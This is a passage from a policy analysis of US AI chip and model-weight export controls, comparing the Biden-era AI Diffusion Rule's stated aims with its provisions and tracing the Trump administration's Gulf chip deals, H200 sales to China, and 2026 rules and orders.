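| The United States must not offshore AI | Biden | American companies with universal status keep at least half their computing power at home | Yes, for those companies |
| Frontier training stays "at home" | White House | Companies can train the largest models in any of the 19 first-tier places | Only if "home" includes allies |
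| The world's AI should run "on American rails" | White House | Validated companies give up Chinese AI chips, but BIS refuses American chips to ordinary buyers above the cap | Partly |
| AI can bring benefits "across the globe" | BIS | Access through APIs and rented inference stays open | Yes, for using models |
| Those who accept safeguards will get models and large clusters | BIS | BIS presumes denial of weights to every second-tier company | Yes for clusters, no for weights |
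| Small orders become easier | White House | Buyers use an exception that requires a certificate | Only where buyers already needed a licence |
| Sales to 18 allies and partners face no restrictions | White House | Buyers sign a certificate and must have a first-tier parent | Partly |
| The United States shares AI broadly with partner countries | Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary | BIS caps 19 NATO members | Depends on who counts as a partner |

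### Security against misuse and diversion

BIS relied on two government assessments from 2024 to show that advanced models were dangerous. In February, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, warned about military uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In April, the Department of Homeland Security found that AI could make it easier for both governments and non-state groups to develop weapons of mass destruction.

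These findings support the control on model weights better than they support the country caps. A small group that wants help with a biological weapon needs a capable model, but not 50,000 chips. BIS's controls on weights and standards for storing them would have made closed models harder to steal. The findings also support denying chips to hostile governments, which need large clusters to train their own military models.

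On China, officials' actions closely matched their statements. The White House wrote that countries of concern were already using AI, some of it American-made, for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance. It wanted to stop those countries from training advanced systems on chips sold abroad, but would let them keep using such chips for ordinary purposes "from telecommunications to banking". Under the regulation, a validated company could have rented chips to a Chinese bank to run a model, but not to the Chinese military.

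For countries such as Portugal and India, the relevant security reason was diversion. Sullivan spoke of "serious circumvention" of the existing controls, and a cap does limit how many chips smugglers can take out of one country. But the cap did not cover small orders, which the White House described as "low-risk", and a smuggler's front company could have signed the same certificate for them as a hospital. The yearly limit on these orders was 1,700 chips, which would cost about $42 million at the $25,000 per chip that Harithas uses, far more than most hospitals would spend.

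Sellers had to report the larger of these orders in advance, but BIS would still have examined small buyers less closely than a large data-centre company applying for a licence. If officials had worried only about smuggling, they would probably have checked small buyers more closely. The cap makes more sense if they also worried about what a legitimate buyer could do with a large cluster.

BIS came close to stating that second worry in its published answers to exporters, where it wrote that it wanted to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time". The last phrase matters because it ties the concern to whatever is most advanced at the moment, whereas a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out. BIS applied the same idea when it let company chip limits rise each quarter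 and let the threshold for weights rise with the best open model.

BIS argued for "staged" diffusion on the grounds that a delay gives governments time to prepare defences. That is reasonable, but the delay helps only if governments use the time, and BIS did not make any step in the schedule depend on whether defences were ready.

### American leadership

The administration was open about wanting the United States to stay ahead. In his speech, Biden said the country led in AI and "must stay in the lead". He warned against offshoring AI as the country had once offshored computer chips. In the preamble, BIS also justified delaying compliance as the best way to further American technological leadership.

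The provision that best fits these statements is the requirement that American companies with universal status keep half their computing power in the United States. Security is a poor explanation for it because, according to Mayer Brown, BIS had determined that chip exports to first-tier countries posed a low national security risk. If chips in Norway or Japan are low-risk, the danger of smuggling is no reason to limit how many an American company may put there.

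According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, one aim was for companies to build large training clusters where the risk of diversion or misuse is relatively low. That would justify requiring them to keep 75% in the first tier, but not requiring them to keep 50% in the United States.

The strongest security argument for the 50% requirement is that the government can protect data centres on American soil in a crisis, but might not be able to protect those in Norway. Officials could also have pointed out that the 2018 act treats technological leadership as part of national security. But Biden's comparison was with chip factories, most of which left the United States because production was cheaper elsewhere, not because an enemy took them. His argument was about industry, and the 50% requirement responded directly to it.

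The rule was still less strict than the rhetoric. The 50% minimum did not apply to American companies without universal status, and even an American company with that status could have put half its chips in other first-tier countries and trained its largest models there. In its fact sheet, the White House wrote that universal status would strengthen "U.S. and allied global leadership while keeping frontier training at home". Since French and Japanese companies could also get that status, "home" may have meant the whole first tier. Sullivan was more accurate in referring to the United States "and closely allied countries", and Biden also said that the United States "and our closest allies" must lead.

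The White House wanted the world's AI to run on American rails, which is harder to reconcile with a cap on American chips. A company that BIS refuses may look for a supplier in another country, and its AI would then run on that country's technology. The aim makes more sense if the rails include data centres that American companies run abroad, because a Brazilian business that could not buy more chips could still have rented computing power from them.

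The administration was plainer with some audiences than with others about what the rule meant for other countries. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the country allocation would let companies develop models "short of the frontier". In the fact sheet, the White House described the same 50,000 chips as a way to ensure that American technology was available to foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, although a cap can only limit how many chips they buy.

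Raimondo promised that the controls would not "stifle innovation or US technological leadership". When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it argued that the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Mondaq's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule's text partly supports Raimondo's claim for American companies, because BIS put no limit on what they could build at home, although chip companies would have lost sales abroad.

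Officials' open statements about leadership fit the rule better than most of the other reasons they gave. The president asked for an American lead when he introduced the document, so that aim was not hidden. Officials were less direct about how that lead would disadvantage friendly countries, and usually presented the disadvantage as an offer of access.

### Benefits "across the globe"

In the preamble, BIS listed healthcare, education, food and climate change as areas where AI could help, citing its October 2024 rule that created the programme for validated data centres. In the press release, BIS added that the world could not realise AI's full potential without the "active participation" of allies and partners.

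The requirement for American companies to keep half their computing power in the United States did not contradict the promise of worldwide benefits, because people can benefit from AI without owning chips and the rule left API access open. The requirement affected which countries got the investment and tax revenue, and which government could order a data centre to stop serving a customer.

The UN resolution of March 2024 was more ambitious. The General Assembly called on countries to help developing states get fair access to AI's benefits and strengthen their own capacity. The resolution is not binding and covers only non-military AI, so it did not prevent the United States from controlling chips and models that also have military uses. But the US officials who sponsored it had accepted that access included some ability to build AI. In the rule, they protected the use of models much more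 carefully than the ability to build them.

The rule made little difference to that ability in the poorest countries, which could afford few chips anyway. Countries with enough money to build something large had more to lose.

BIS made its most specific promise to companies in such countries. It wrote in the press release that secure foreign companies would have access to the most advanced American models and to the large clusters "necessary to train those models". It added that those willing to accept safety and security measures "will receive access" to both.

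The regulation fulfilled the part about clusters. By 2027 a Polish company with national status could have had 320,000 H100 equivalents in Poland. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about nine days. But the conditions for having the chips barred the company from using them for that run without BIS's permission.

The part about models was true only in that the company could use them, since BIS would have reviewed licence applications for the weights with a presumption of denial. Under paragraph 8 of the conditions, a validated company could store controlled weights outside the first tier only in a facility that a first-tier company owned or operated. So the Polish company could not have stored controlled weights in its own data centre in Poland, even if the building met every security standard in the regulation, although an American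 company could have stored them in an identical building next door.

The White House also overstated how much easier small orders would become. It called the exception for up to 1,700 chips "an improvement over the status quo", which was true in the Emirates and perhaps 20 other second-tier countries, where the 2023 licence requirement already applied. But a university in Kraków would have had to sign a certificate for chips that it could previously have bought without one.

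The fact sheet was also vague about larger quantities. The White House wrote that companies with universal status could place up to 7% of their computing power "in countries around the world", probably hundreds of thousands of chips. But the limit applied to each country, and a company would have needed almost 2.9 million chips for 7% to equal 200,000. A company with a million chips could have placed only 70,000 in any one country, so the White House's estimate was accurate only for the second tier as a whole.

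### Trust among allies

Raimondo said that the rule would help build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world" and that it took account of allies' desire to share in the benefits of AI. Officials described the trusted group differently. BIS wrote of "certain allies and partners", the White House of "18 key allies and partners", and Raimondo of "partner countries". BIS's wording was the most careful, because BIS acknowledged with "certain" that it had left some allies out. In describing the country cap, the White House also implied that Poland and Portugal were not "close allies", although the United States has a treaty obligation to help defend both.

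BIS's web page about the rule also indicates whom officials considered partners. BIS listed remarks there by Thea Kendler, the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, at a forum for export-control specialists. It also listed a speech Raimondo gave in November 2024, before the rule came out, to the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study the risks of advanced models. By including the speech, BIS connected the rule with international cooperation on AI safety.

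Two of the network's founding members, Kenya and Singapore, were in the second tier. The United States was willing to work with their governments on testing dangerous models, but if an American developer had applied to send the weights of such a model to a company from either country, BIS would have presumed denial. There may be good reasons for the difference, since researchers can test a model through an API and smuggling is a concern in Singapore, a trading hub. But when officials called a country a trusted partner, they did not mean that they trusted it with the technology itself.

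Chip sales to the 18 first-tier partners still came with conditions. Buyers had to sign a certificate, and those with second-tier parent companies could not use the exception at all. The White House wrote that "no restrictions" applied to these sales, which was a fair simplification for most companies in France or Japan because the burdens on them were small.

Officials also promised that allies and companies would know what to expect. Sullivan said the rule gave "greater clarity", and BIS said the predictability of its three-year plan would help industry. Companies with national status could predict their limits, because BIS published them for each quarter to the end of 2027. Governments had much less certainty, because they did not know what assurances would raise their cap or what they would have to do to join the first tier.

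Universal status was also less secure than the White House suggested in calling it "global and enduring". Paragraph 5 of the conditions required a company to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS could then require a licence for the move or set extra conditions for entering a country.

The White House presented arrangements with other governments as a way to build "shared values" about AI, but a government that signed one would receive a higher chip cap in return. This exchange could have built trust over time, but it did not require any.

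The White House also wrote that the rule followed ten months of discussions with industry, members of Congress from both parties, and foreign allies and partners. EU officials and chip companies still objected to the rule, but after those discussions their objections are unlikely to have surprised the administration. Officials who said they were sharing AI with allies had probably already heard from some of those allies that the rule would restrict them.

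BIS based its trust in companies partly on their conduct and partly on their nationality. A Polish data-centre company could not have earned the universal status open to an American one, however well it met the security conditions.

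## The withdrawal of May 2025 and the bilateral deals that followed

The Commerce Department gave two main reasons for abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), says the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. It also says the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

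The first reason concerns American companies, and the second concerns how foreign governments felt about their rank. Neither is about who should have advanced AI. Commerce did not argue that Poland or India needed more computing power than the rule allowed, and it did not mention the control on model weights or the worldwide benefits that Biden officials had promised. It closed by saying that the United States would "maintain global AI dominance", a blunter statement of the Biden administration's wish to stay ahead.

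Commerce promised to formalize the repeal and issue a replacement later. BIS wanted "a much simpler rule", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, but another firm, Baker McKenzie, noted that the department did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, spoke of an "inclusive strategy" with "trusted foreign countries around the world". He did not name those countries or say how a country could become one, whereas in January BIS had published a list and two conditions for joining it.

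Commerce issued three guidance documents the same day, which the law firm Steptoe summarises. In one, BIS warned that Chinese companies had probably broken American export law in making certain advanced chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line. Any company in the world that bought, stored or used these chips could therefore face American penalties. The Diffusion Rule had required only validated companies to give up Chinese AI chips.

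In another document, BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a data centre would train models for a Chinese company and the models could be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The last document listed eleven warning signs of smuggling. Jenner & Block thought the guidance largely restated existing policy, while Steptoe took it as a sign that BIS would interpret the older controls broadly.

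In April seven Republican senators had told Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in a letter that the rule would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The guidance made those substitutes legally risky, and Commerce issued it on the same day that it removed the caps on American chips.

### Why the Gulf states had to bargain

The withdrawal put most second-tier countries back where they had been in 2024. A company in Portugal, India or Malaysia could buy chips without a licence unless its parent was from China or another embargoed country. Companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia still needed a licence under the 2023 requirement, which the Trump administration continued to enforce, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains.

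Commerce could therefore offer Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates export licences, which Portugal did not need. The first large chip agreements were with those two Gulf states, and this leverage explains that at least as well as any theory about which countries Washington trusted. It also helped that both had a great deal of money to invest and energy for data centres.

### The agreement with the Emirates

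On 15 May 2025, the day exporters would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the president of the Emirates, unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest outside the United States. G42 would build the campus and run it with several American companies. The computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services throughout the region.

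MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* pointed out that the official statements did not specify which chips the campus would use. The quantities come from press reports. NDTV reported that the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. If G42 bought 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s a year, equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, it would reach that total in four to seven years.

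The Diffusion Rule would not have allowed an agreement of this size. With national status, G42 could have had up to 320,000 H100 equivalents in the Emirates in 2027, and at the reported pace it would have passed that limit in its second year. The American companies' share would have been about 920,000 H100 equivalents a year. If four companies had split one year's supply equally, each would have needed about 3.3 million H100 equivalents worldwide to stay under the 7% limit for one country.

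The Emirati deal resembled the Biden scheme more in how it divided the chips than in how many it allowed. In January 2025 BIS had made hosting American cloud companies the easiest way for a second-tier country to exceed its cap. Four months later the Trump administration reserved four-fifths of the Emirati chips for buyers other than G42, mainly American companies. Both administrations apparently wanted American companies to control most of the computing power in a large foreign hub. But these companies are the world's biggest buyers of chips, so they would probably have taken a large share anyway.

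#### Investment in return for chips

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit lists more than $200 billion in commercial deals and an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. The pledge runs for ten years, and NDTV reported that the Emirates had not divided it into specific projects. Meeting it would take about a quarter of Emirati economic output each year, which is a good reason to doubt that the Emirates will invest the full amount.

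The condition attached to the chips was narrower, requiring the Emirates to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received. If each chip costs $50,000 with the equipment around it, 500,000 chips a year would cost $25 billion, and ten years of matching investment would come to $250 billion, less than a fifth of the pledge.

American officials used the timing of licences to enforce this condition. They issued the first in October 2025, nearly five months after the agreement and only once the Emirates had made concrete plans for a matching investment, according to a US official cited in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The official did not disclose the value of the chips or of the investment. These licences were for American companies' projects, and G42 had to wait until 19 November.

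In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, Commerce said that G42 could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's three-year limit for all ordinary licence applicants in the Emirates combined. It also exceeds the rule's limit of 100,000 for one company with national status at the end of 2025.

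The agreement was far more generous than the Diffusion Rule in its long-term totals, but a year after the signing it had not yet given G42 a clear advantage. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had arrived, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. By then the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a company with national status 170,000 H100 equivalents in one country. If BIS had approved G42 for that status, the company could have had at least as many chips that spring under the rule.

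#### Security conditions

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so officials were apparently still settling the details when they announced the approvals. By contrast, BIS had published 19 paragraphs of conditions in January 2025.

Most of what is known about the safeguards comes from the Emirati side. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes regular audits, outside checks and supervision by both governments. G42 is also testing a system that would let American partners see in real time who is using American chips in the Emirates. According to the embassy, the system tracks every workload cryptographically.

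If it works as described, the system would reveal more than the ping times BIS suggested in January 2025, which show where a chip is but not who is using it. But the embassy is promoting the partnership, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the system "a voluntary framework". A voluntary system protects Washington less than a licence condition would, because G42 could stop using it without breaking American law.

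In July 2026 Commerce dropped the licence requirement for the Emirati government, for G42 and its affiliate Core42, and for American companies operating in the Emirates, including Amazon and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). It did so by moving the Emirates into Country Group A:5, the list of trusted partners that BIS had decided not to use for the first tier.

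Commerce cited the Emirates' long cooperation against Iran, its help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, its trade with the United States and its investments there of more than $1 trillion. Freifeld reports no reason related to chip smuggling, which was half of the published test for the first tier in 2025. Holland & Knight reports that four months later BIS imposed a new licence requirement on the Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

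### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The memorandum gave the kingdom access to American technology, according to Washington Technology's *US and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* (2025). Saudi Arabia also raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*. Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* describes the link between chips and investment as White House policy and says the talks took longer than many expected.

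On 19 November Commerce approved the same number of chips for Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, as for G42. The two companies have different projects and are unlikely to have needed exactly the same number, so Commerce may have chosen the figure to avoid offending either Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which are neighbours and rivals.

The Middle East Institute memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of data centres needs about 500,000 chips. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would take up 70 megawatts. Humain and Nvidia had announced plans for up to 500 megawatts over five years, so Humain would need several more US approvals to reach that total.

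Humain had more control over its data centres than G42 had in Abu Dhabi under the Emirati agreement. It belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In September it launched its own cloud service on Nvidia chips for government and business customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

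Humain also rents computing power to Americans. The National reports that in October 2026 Humain announced an 84-megawatt expansion, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. The Diffusion Rule's share limits covered chips a company owned, so an American customer could probably have rented from a Saudi company under that rule too.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf agreements were separate bargains with two rich governments. For other countries, the Trump administration started a sales programme in July 2025, when Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". The stack is everything needed to run an AI service, from chips to applications.

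On 16 March 2026, days after BIS withdrew a draft rule on chips, the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes American exports, invited industry to take part. Groups of companies led by American industry had 90 days from 1 April to propose packages. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a "full-stack" package as AI hardware, data-centre storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries.

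A group can apply in either of two forms. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer and keep its package ready to sell. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular foreign project and supplies only the layers the project needs. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups in consultation with other departments, including State and Energy.

This approach reverses the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which BIS ranked the buyers and let any American company sell to them within the limits. Under the export programme, the government selects the sellers. The programme does not guarantee any country a number of chips or specify which countries will receive offers first.

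A health ministry that accepts a full package gets a working system from one group of suppliers, with American government backing. Without the package, it would have to choose the chips, models and security software itself and make them work together. But with the package, it depends on that group for the whole system. Replacing an American model with a French or Chinese one could mean renegotiating the contract, and the companies selling the ministry its computers would also be protecting its data.

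The Fudan analysis argues that Washington can use a small set of approved suppliers to influence where computing power goes without reviewing every project. The analysis comes from a Chinese university and is critical of American policy throughout, but this conclusion follows from the way the programme selects companies. It is less clear how many countries would accept a complete package. Humain buys chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm and has agreements with both Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. A buyer with Humain's money can assemble its own stack, so the programme is more likely to attract governments with small budgets and few engineers.

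### H200 chips for China

The largest departure from the Biden policy concerned China. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026.

According to Covington, chips qualify for case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read and write data) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, well under the limit, while the B200's is more than twice the H200's. The TPP formula doesn't include memory, which the bandwidth limit partly makes up for.

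The seller must also meet nine requirements. It must show that it has enough chips for American customers and that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity from them. For each chip, the total computing power it sells to China cannot exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers cannot be military users, and they must screen anyone who rents the chips remotely.

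An independent American laboratory must also test the chips, or a sample of them, before export. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing. On 14 January Trump put a 25% tariff on such imports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government routes the chips through the United States and taxes them on arrival. BIS still presumed it would deny licenses to ship the same chips to China directly from Taiwan.

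Like the percentages that BIS set for American cloud companies in January 2025, the 50% limit fixes a ratio instead of a quantity. But it counts only sales of the same model, so it keeps Chinese buyers behind American ones in H200s without limiting China's total computing power relative to America's.

Kessler argued that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. Critics doubted that the controls would work. According to the Fudan analysis, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that BIS would have difficulty checking where the chips went and who used them. He expected the sales to speed up China's military modernisation despite the conditions.

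#### What reached China

Almost no H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, and in January it reportedly told them it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

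ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Reuters had earlier reported that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

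Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

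These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales or the Reuters figure is too high. If the Reuters figure is right, the stock in Hong Kong is twelve times the three-year allocation that BIS had set for a country such as Portugal.

American officials approved sales on a scale that the Biden administration had ruled out, but the Chinese government then blocked most of them. The episode is therefore better evidence of what the US government would permit than of what China gained.

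### Who gained and who lost

The table compares the treatment of seven buyers under the January 2025 rule with their treatment after Commerce stopped enforcing it. The numbers are in H100 equivalents.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule | Practice from May 2025 until the new rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Portugal | 1,700 chips a year without a licence; more within the country's cap or with validated status | No licence and no cap |
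| French company buying at home | No licence, but a certificate | No licence and no certificate |
| American cloud company building in Malaysia | With universal status, up to 7% of its chips there | No licence and no limit |
| G42 in the Emirates | With national status, up to 320,000 in 2027 | Approval for about 133,000 in November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | With national status, up to 320,000 in 2027 | Approval for about 133,000 in November 2025; more by negotiation |
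| University in Jordan | 1,700 chips a year without a licence | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
| ByteDance in China | Denial presumed | Case-by-case review for H200s; denial presumed for stronger chips |

Most buyers in the second tier gained from the withdrawal, including those in Malaysia and Brazil, where developers had planned sites far above the cap. American cloud companies could build in those countries without keeping half their chips at home. France and the other first-tier partners kept their access but lost their advantage over neighbours such as Portugal.

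The losers were mostly small buyers in places like Jordan, which already needed licences under the 2023 rule and had no trillion-dollar pledge to offer. The Biden rule would have made small purchases easier for them. American developers that had hoped the caps would slow foreign competitors also lost, though they had rarely made that argument explicitly.

No single system replaced the published formula. Most countries went back to buying freely, and the Gulf states negotiated terms that neither side made public. From January 2026, the only limit on quantity that BIS both published and applied was the one on sales to China. The conditions for Chinese companies to buy an H200 were in the Federal Register.

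### Bargaining as a way to share chips

Supporters of the Gulf deals can point out that the uniform country cap was crude. In negotiations, officials could match the number of chips to a project and ask for something in return. The Middle East Institute argues that the deals also keep Gulf data centres on American technology and give American cloud companies a base for serving Asia and Africa before Chinese suppliers do.

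The Emirates offer some support for this. Al Otaiba says his country is "not hedging" between American and Chinese technology, and according to Fudan it agreed to remove Huawei equipment. But Microsoft and G42 had already signed a security agreement in April 2024, under Biden, in consultation with both governments. Biden officials had therefore got commitments from the Emirates before the Diffusion Rule existed, and the rule's provisions for government assurances would have let them seek more.

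The investment is harder to assess. Both Gulf states would have put money into American companies and property without any chip agreement, so only investment beyond that amount counts as a gain. Neither government has published figures that separate the new investment from the rest. The dollar-for-dollar condition is the best evidence that some of it was new, because officials held back licences until they saw investment plans.

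Bargaining also made access hard to predict. Even the Middle East Institute, which favours the deals, asked Commerce to publish its security requirements and set a timetable for deliveries. It warned that chips lose value quickly as new generations appear, so a delay of several months can erase much of the return on a data centre. Companies also had to interpret the president's remarks. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would send Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Emirates, although Trump had said that they would not leave the United States (Associated Press, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE*, 2025).

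Another objection is that access depended on payment or favour. The tariff on H200s gave the US government a direct financial interest in sales to a country it considered a military rival. If an H200 was too dangerous to sell to China, a 25% payment did not make it safer. Officials could answer that the chip was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best, and that the tariff only took a share of sales they would have allowed anyway. But Trump announced the permission and the payment together in December 2025, so nobody can tell whether he would have allowed the sales without the payment.

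The evidence of favouritism is weaker. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links the H200 decision to Trump's strong personal relationship with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had lobbied for months, but the administration never agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful Blackwell chips, which he had also requested. His access to the president may have helped Nvidia without deciding the policy.

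Case-by-case review also works only if officials check the buyers well. The New York Times reported that Commerce had cleared dozens of Chinese companies to buy or handle the chips, well beyond the ten that Reuters had reported earlier, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The Times investigated one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building at its address. Corporate records linked its owners to an investment firm that Washington had restricted in 2024, and two analysts suspected the company was a front. Under a presumption of denial, BIS would probably have refused New Matrix without having to find out who owned it.

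The Diffusion Rule also left room for bargaining, but a country whose talks failed would still have had its published allocation. G42 and Humain had no published allocation to rely on while their talks dragged on through the summer and autumn of 2025.

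## The draft, the order and the new rule of 2026

The Gulf agreements settled how many chips two states could have, but the Trump administration had no general policy for other countries. It drafted one early in 2026 and withdrew it. In June it used a licence order against a single American developer, and in November it issued the regulation that finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The draft withdrawn in March

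In February 2026 Commerce sent a draft rule on chip exports for interagency review, which lets other departments object before publication. It withdrew the draft on 13 March. The draft would have set conditions according to the size of an order, with thresholds at about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The conditions included assurances from the buyer's government. The US government might also have asked for investment in American data centres, even from allies.

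How generous these steps were depends on which chip officials had in mind. If they meant H100s, the step at 100,000 equals the doubled allocation that a second-tier country could have earned in 2025. If they meant GB300s, 100,000 chips have the computing power of about 380,000 H100s, which exceeds what a single company with national status could have held in a country in 2027. The 2025 rule avoided this ambiguity by counting computing power rather than chips.

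The steps applied to orders, whereas the 2025 allocation applied to countries. A buyer can split one project into several orders more easily than a country can hide its total, so BIS would have had to add up related purchases. But a scheme based on orders would have spared officials from ranking Poland against Spain.

Allies would have lost the most from the change. In 2025 a French company buying chips for use in France needed only to sign a certificate. Under the draft, it might have had to wait for a promise from its own government or help pay for data centres in the United States. Biden officials had required American companies to keep part of their computing power in the United States, but had not asked foreign buyers to finance any of it. The draft's investment condition resembles the one in the Emirati agreement, but would have covered countries that Washington had never treated as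 a smuggling risk.

Commerce denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule. The denial was fair with regard to country tiers, since the draft's conditions became stricter as orders got larger. It was less convincing on government assurances, which the 2025 rule had also offered as a way to get more chips. Because Commerce withdrew the draft, it is stronger evidence of what some officials were ready to propose than of what the administration as a whole wanted.

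### The June order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide. The government authorised some trusted partners to use them, and Anthropic restored access.

The wording helps explain why the shutdown was so broad. American export law defines a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they are. A developer that sells access through an app or an API does not normally know its users' citizenship, so it could not quickly have separated an American in Paris from a French student in Boston. The order would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees unless the government exempted them. The 2025 control on weights had avoided that problem with its waiver for permanent staff at first-tier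 companies.

The legal basis was export licensing, which is an awkward fit for the use of a model. WilmerHale, discussing the November rule, notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Someone who uses a model through an API likewise receives answers, not the model. The government could reply that an answer may contain controlled technical information, such as instructions for making a weapon. That argument is strong for some answers, but most questions people ask a model have nothing to do with controlled technology.

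The 2025 rule had left this kind of use open to people almost everywhere. The regulations, in a copy CustomsMobile checked on 26 August 2026, about two months after the order, still let validated data-centre companies offer API access unless equivalent restrictions applied to computing in the United States. An order that covers a model wherever it runs is the sort of restriction this exception allows for. The June order was therefore consistent with the text, but it showed how little assurance the text gave foreign customers.

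It also weakens the argument that countries can share in AI's benefits without holding the technology. A Portuguese bank that relied on Anthropic to run one of the two models would have lost access to it overnight, through no fault of its own. If the bank had held the weights on its own servers, no American company could have switched the model off, but BIS had planned to presume denial of license applications for that kind of transfer.

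The order is limited evidence of a general policy, since it concerned one company and two models, and Anthropic soon restored access. But it shows that officials would restrict use itself if a model worried them enough. It also limited access to the United States, with no standing list of allies, and left officials to admit trusted partners afterwards.

### The control on rented computing power

In November BIS turned its attention back to chips and the customers who rent them. Chinese companies could not freely buy advanced chips, but they could use them through data centres in other countries, including some in South-East Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, provided such access using chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S.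 AI tech* reports that American officials also suspected it of sending the chips themselves to China. Renting was largely legal, unlike smuggling, but both let Chinese developers use hardware that Washington had refused to let them buy.

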